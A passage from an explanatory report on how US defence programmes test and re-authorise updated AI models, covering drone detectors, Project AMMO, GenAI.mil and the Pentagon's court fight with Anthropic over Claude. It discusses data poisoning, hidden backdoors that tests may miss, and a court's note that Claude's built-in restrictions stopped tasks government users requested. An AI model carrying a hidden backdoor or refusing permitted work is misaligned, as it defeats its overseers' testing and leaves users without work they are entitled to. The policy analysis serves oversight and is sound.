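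When the office changes the architecture, it replaces the detector with a different design. This usually brings in new libraries and a new borrowed model, which ordinary scanners can check. Those scanners would detect much less of a change in data source, although that change may be more dangerous. Old test results also lose some of their value when the architecture changes. Because TrojAI's results were uneven, a backdoor scanner that worked on the old design needs to be tested again on the new one.

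Learning during operation is the hardest to fit into any approval system, because the weights change between approvals. An enemy who stages scenes for the drone can influence the model without waiting for the office to retrain it. The signed training record also stops working as a safeguard after the first update, because the weights no longer match the hash in the record. The system must then either reject its own model or stop checking. DoD treats when a model stops learning as an operational risk decision and says that configuration management and monitoring matter whatever the choice.

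A safer way to get much of the same benefit is to have a frozen copy of the model serve the analysts while a second copy learns in the background. The office sends the second copy through the gates before it takes over. This replaces continuous learning with frequent retraining, though an enemy can stage some of the data.

Supporters of the four views have not given a ruling on each of these cases, but their principles suggest the following.

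| Change | Existing rules | cATO | MLSecOps | Replace the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New weights, same source | Assess Only; usually no new ATO | Release once the model passes the agreed gates | Data checks, a new training record and two approvals | Release, then attack tests |
| New data source | New ATO if the source changes the risk posture | Return to the AO if the source is outside the agreed limits | Vet the source and compare its data with a verified sample | Release if the critical controls still hold |
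| New architecture | Assess Only with new scans; the AO decides | Release if the new parts pass, with new test limits | Repeat every release test | Restart the attack tests |
| Learning during operation | The AO accepts the risk and requires monitoring | Poor fit, because there is no release to check | Allow only frozen, recorded versions into service | Test constantly, though the model may change faster than the tests |

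The views differ most on routine retraining, the most frequent change, and least on a new data source, because even a supporter of fast release has reason to stop when unknown suppliers start providing the training data. Britain's Secure by Design has no certificate to renew, so the system's owner would decide whether the new model is acceptable.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a useful process for approving changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Lugo and Davis's proposal would bring the Pentagon closer to this approach by making programmes say in advance what triggers a new authorisation.

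For the drone office, such a plan could cover models trained on footage from the same aircraft, with the same labelling contractor, code and architecture. Each model would have to reach a minimum score for every type of vehicle, including rare launchers. Any model outside those limits would go back to the AO. The plan would stop the office from deciding each month, under pressure to deliver, whether its own change was significant, but it would not improve the detection of hidden backdoors.

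### How defence programmes have handled updates

The Navy's Project AMMO, which comes closest to the drone example, works on models that recognise objects such as mines in sonar pictures from uncrewed undersea vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the project with the Navy, brought in tools from five companies to track training runs, monitor performance and shrink models to fit a vehicle's computer. The unit reported that the time to update a model fell from about six months to days.

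That is a large improvement in speed, but it does not show how many faulty updates the new process would catch, or how many the six-month process caught. Undersea vehicles have little bandwidth, so a crew would normally have to recover one before loading a new model. On a long mission, the wait for recovery could be longer than the retraining and checks.

The Army set up Project Linchpin to give many programmes a shared environment for training, testing and delivering models, starting with the TITAN intelligence ground station. In principle, this makes updates easier to judge, because assessors can run the same tests on the old and new versions, even if the two come from different companies. But the records may be less detailed than supporters of MLSecOps would like. In 2024 Army officials dropped the idea of requiring a full AI bill of materials, which suppliers worried would reveal trade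 secrets, and chose a short summary card for each model instead. An AO can learn from a card what a model is for and roughly how its makers trained it, but is less likely to learn that they used a new labelling contractor for the latest version.

The question also applies to the much larger models on GenAI.mil, a site the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Hegseth's target is to field the newest models within 30 days of public release, and any checks have to fit in that time. The Pentagon also has to judge changes it did not make, to models whose training data it has probably never seen.

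A lawsuit over Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic, produced an unusually detailed public account of how the Pentagon checks new versions of a model. The government authorised Claude for use at IL4 and IL5 in June 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon still test the security of each new model and evaluate it independently before it goes into operational use. Testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baseline models and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation.

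The service thus has one authorisation, and every new version gets its own tests. This is close to the division between infrastructure and model in DoD's guide, applied to a model that DoD did not train.

### Models that a supplier can change

A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers could replace the weights overnight under the same product name. The customer doesn't hold the weights, so it can't hash them to detect a change. It has to compare the model's answers over time instead, for example by sending the same few hundred test pictures every day. That would reveal a general change in behaviour but probably not a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

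A model that the supplier delivers into a government-controlled cloud is easier to manage. The customer can record its hash, keep it for as long as the contract allows and test a replacement before switching. The supplier still decides what the next version will be like. SR-8, the control on notification agreements, helps because a contract can require the supplier to announce changes and withdrawals well in advance.

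The Pentagon could also make changes itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) points out that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade military AI, with or without their help. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to obtaining these rights. The rights are of limited use without the weights, the training records and people who know how to retrain the model.

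### The dispute over Anthropic

This kind of influence is at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that has reached two courts. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data.

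Much of the argument was about when a supplier can affect a model. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could influence its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

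On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found no dispute that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Changing Claude means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon can test first. The judge noted that the government had not explained in the record why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. She held that the designation before her was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism and broke the law the Pentagon had relied on.

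Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. It noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority's answer on updates was that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".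 The majority read the law as covering such influence whatever the supplier's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required subversive, deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court said it did not dispute the California court's conclusions under the other statute, which defines supply-chain risk more narrowly. The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The California judge found that it was punishing criticism, while the appeals court majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

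The two accounts of the technology are easier for an AO to reconcile, because a supplier may be unable to change the version in service and still have great influence over the next one. Keeping the old version avoids that influence, but the model then falls behind, as the drone model does during a long review. The protection that testing gives depends on what the supplier might have changed. Testers can find many built-in refusals by asking the model to do the tasks that users will need, but they could easily miss a deliberately hidden backdoor. That difficulty applies to every supplier of large models, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

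Excluding a supplier also forces a change of model. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer told organisations across the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A team that switches to another company's model has more to test than after almost any routine update, because the architecture, training data and refusal behaviour all change at once.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
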